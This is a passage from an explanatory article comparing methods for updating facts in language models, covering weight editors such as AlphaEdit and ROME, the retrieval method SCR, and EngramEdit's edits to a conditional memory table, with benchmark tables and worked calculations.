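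*WikiBigEdit* (2025), the benchmark of real Wikidata changes on which Ma and colleagues tested StableEdit, supports the same conclusion. Many editing methods performed poorly on its more than 500,000 questions, and simpler alternatives to editing sometimes worked better. The comparison included retrieval and continual fine-tuning. StableEdit later completed half a million of these edits, so the result does not establish a fixed limit on weight editing.

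### Reasoning models and events

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more opportunities to recover its old knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on zsRE:

| Method, after sequential edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
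| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and ended by naming Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the true one. The edit changed the first word, but the later reasoning overrode it. Some resistance to a false fact is reasonable, and a true correction might meet less. But SCR's facts were just as false, and the model accepted most of them.

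Weight editing does not have to damage a reasoning model's general skills, at least within the first 100 edits. On five sets of mathematics problems, the unedited model averaged 53.5 percent. It averaged 53.1 percent after 100 AlphaEdit edits, while ROME reduced the average to zero.

News usually arrives as events, which can change several facts at once. Ren and colleagues tested updates of this kind with a dataset called ELKEN. The unedited Llama 3.1 model answered 7.1 percent of questions about the new events correctly. AlphaEdit raised this to 14.2 percent and SCR to 53.0 percent. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 56.7 percent to 20.0 percent with AlphaEdit and to 50.9 percent with SCR.

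SCR and the editors received different information. SCR stored the text of each event, but the editors needed subject, relation and object, so GPT-4o first split the events into triples. The instructions for GPT-4o include an example in which Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its head. The triples given for that example record the company and its head but omit Bergen. An editor cannot insert a detail missing from its input, so part of AlphaEdit's low score may come from the conversion. Having to convert events is still a practical disadvantage of these editors.

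### Fragile directions

Ren and colleagues explain the damage from weight editing by the shape of the hidden states. They collected hidden states for 100,000 texts and split them into perpendicular directions. The states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1, the measure of variation is about 40 million times as large for the strongest direction as for the weakest. For direction $k$, they define the relative change from an edit as

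$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $c_k$ is how far the edit moves the hidden state along that direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the state along it before the edit. Suppose the state normally has a size of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an edit moves it by 0.1 along each. The relative change is 0.01 for the first direction and 10 for the second, so later layers receive a signal along the second that is far outside its usual range. If 100 such edits all move the state the same way, the relative change is 100 times as large.

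The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that the weak directions matter to the model's answers. In the reasoning model, a single edit produced a relative change above 1 in more than 99.9 percent of directions in six of the seven layers measured. The result held for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, with nearly identical averages, although only AlphaEdit still works after a long series of edits. Zhang and colleagues had also found that random changes to the least influential parts of a weight matrix did little harm. Those parts are directions in the weights, not the hidden states, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

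Relative change tracked performance during sequential editing with some methods. Its rank correlation with efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which was not statistically significant. Both relative change and damage should grow with the number of edits, so a strong correlation could appear even if neither caused the other.

Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis and say that a large relative change does not by itself imply failure. They also say that their results do not justify rejecting weight editing altogether, which may still work under carefully constrained conditions.

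### What retrieval costs

Editing weights takes time once, while retrieval adds time to every question. With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds per answer and the AlphaEdit model took 0.83. AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, or nearly four hours for 1,000, whereas adding a text to SCR's store took almost no time. At these speeds, SCR's slower answers would cancel out the four hours saved after about 15,000 questions. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a team whose facts change every day might never recover the time spent on editing.

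The search can also miss the right text. With 1,000 facts in the store, SCR's efficacy was 76 percent when the search returned only the best match, 91 percent when it returned five texts, and 88 percent when it returned ten, so returning more texts does not always help. When the search returned three texts, efficacy fell from 95 percent with 100 stored facts to 86 percent with 1,000.

Retrieval works less well for the consequences of an edit than for the edited fact itself. Retrieving five texts instead of one raised portability only from 40 to 45 percent. A question about the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator does not name Andrew Stanton, so a search may not find the text about his new job. Even if it does, the model has to combine that text with facts from its weights, and it may answer from what it learned in training instead.

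The old answer also remains in the model, so the model can still give it whenever the search fails or someone runs a copy without the store. A wrapper around `days_to_seconds` has the same weakness, because any code that calls the original function directly still gets 84,600.

### A memory with addresses

Some recent models have a component that falls between these two approaches. At each position in a text, the model looks up the last few tokens in a large table of learned vectors and feeds the results into the rest of the network. This is called conditional memory, and DeepSeek's version is called Engram. Its designers wanted to add capacity with little extra computation, but the table also gives an editor entries with readable addresses, which ordinary feed-forward layers lack.

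Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edit only this table. Their model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 68.5 billion weights, of which 31.4 billion belong to the table. It looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens. If each word is one token, "the work of Robert Millikan" leads to entries for "Robert Millikan", "of Robert Millikan" and "work of Robert Millikan". The method has four steps:

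1. The model writes four rewordings of the prompt for each edit.
2. Gradient descent finds one shift in the memory's output, at the end of the subject's name, that produces the new answer across all the wordings.
3. The editor lists which table entries each wording uses.
4. It divides the shift among those entries, with larger penalties for changing short or common ones, since unrelated text is more likely to use them.

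The last step is a least-squares problem:

$$\min_U\; \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

$A$ records which wording uses which entry, and $B$ holds the wanted shifts. The change to entry $j$ is $u_j$, a row of $U$, and its penalty is $\lambda_j$. Suppose one wording contains "of Robert Millikan" and another "did Robert Millikan", and each needs a shift of 1. Ignoring four-token entries and word frequency, the paper's settings give a penalty of 0.41 for the two-token entry and 0.11 for each three-token entry. The best solution changes "Robert Millikan" by 0.33 and each longer entry by 0.61, so both wordings get 0.93 of the shift they need. A new wording that shares only "Robert Millikan" gets 0.33. With a penalty of 0.11 on every entry, the new wording would get 0.64, but so would any other sentence containing "Robert Millikan".

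The table compares this method with MoEEdit, a locate-and-edit method for models that divide their feed-forward layers into separate experts, as this one does. Both made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Dataset and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, unedited | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| CounterFact, MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| CounterFact, EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
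| zsRE, unedited | 36.9% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| zsRE, MoEEdit | 85.1% | 78.7% | 44.4% |
| zsRE, EngramEdit | 97.3% | 93.7% | 38.3% |

After 5,000 edits, EngramEdit still had high efficacy on both CounterFact and zsRE, and kept a clear lead in generalization. The model also retained over 96 percent of its average score on six tests of general ability, though each test had only 100 examples. The largest drop was in recognizing paraphrases. The editing scores are not comparable with SCR's because they come from comparing two candidate answers on CounterFact and from teacher forcing on zsRE.

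The multi-step test did use freely written answers. After edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, the model correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions when it reasoned in writing, versus about 8 percent for fine-tuning, the next best method. Without written reasoning, it answered fewer than 10 percent correctly, regardless of the number of steps. As with ROME, written reasoning probably helps because it puts the needed names into the text.

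Cai and colleagues also tested something close to reverting a single patch. To remove one fact, they switched off, on average, fewer than five of the 9,253 changed entries. Of 5,850 prompts that had favoured the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. When they instead switched off the same number of entries belonging to other facts, none of the prompts stopped favouring the new answer.

However, some entries serve several edits. If one team corrected Millikan's profession and another his birthplace, both corrections would probably change the entry for "Robert Millikan", and switching it off would weaken both. The same entry is active in every question about him, so an edit could also damage other facts about him, and the specificity tests do not cover those facts. The method has so far been tested on one model, and it cannot repair a model trained without such a table.
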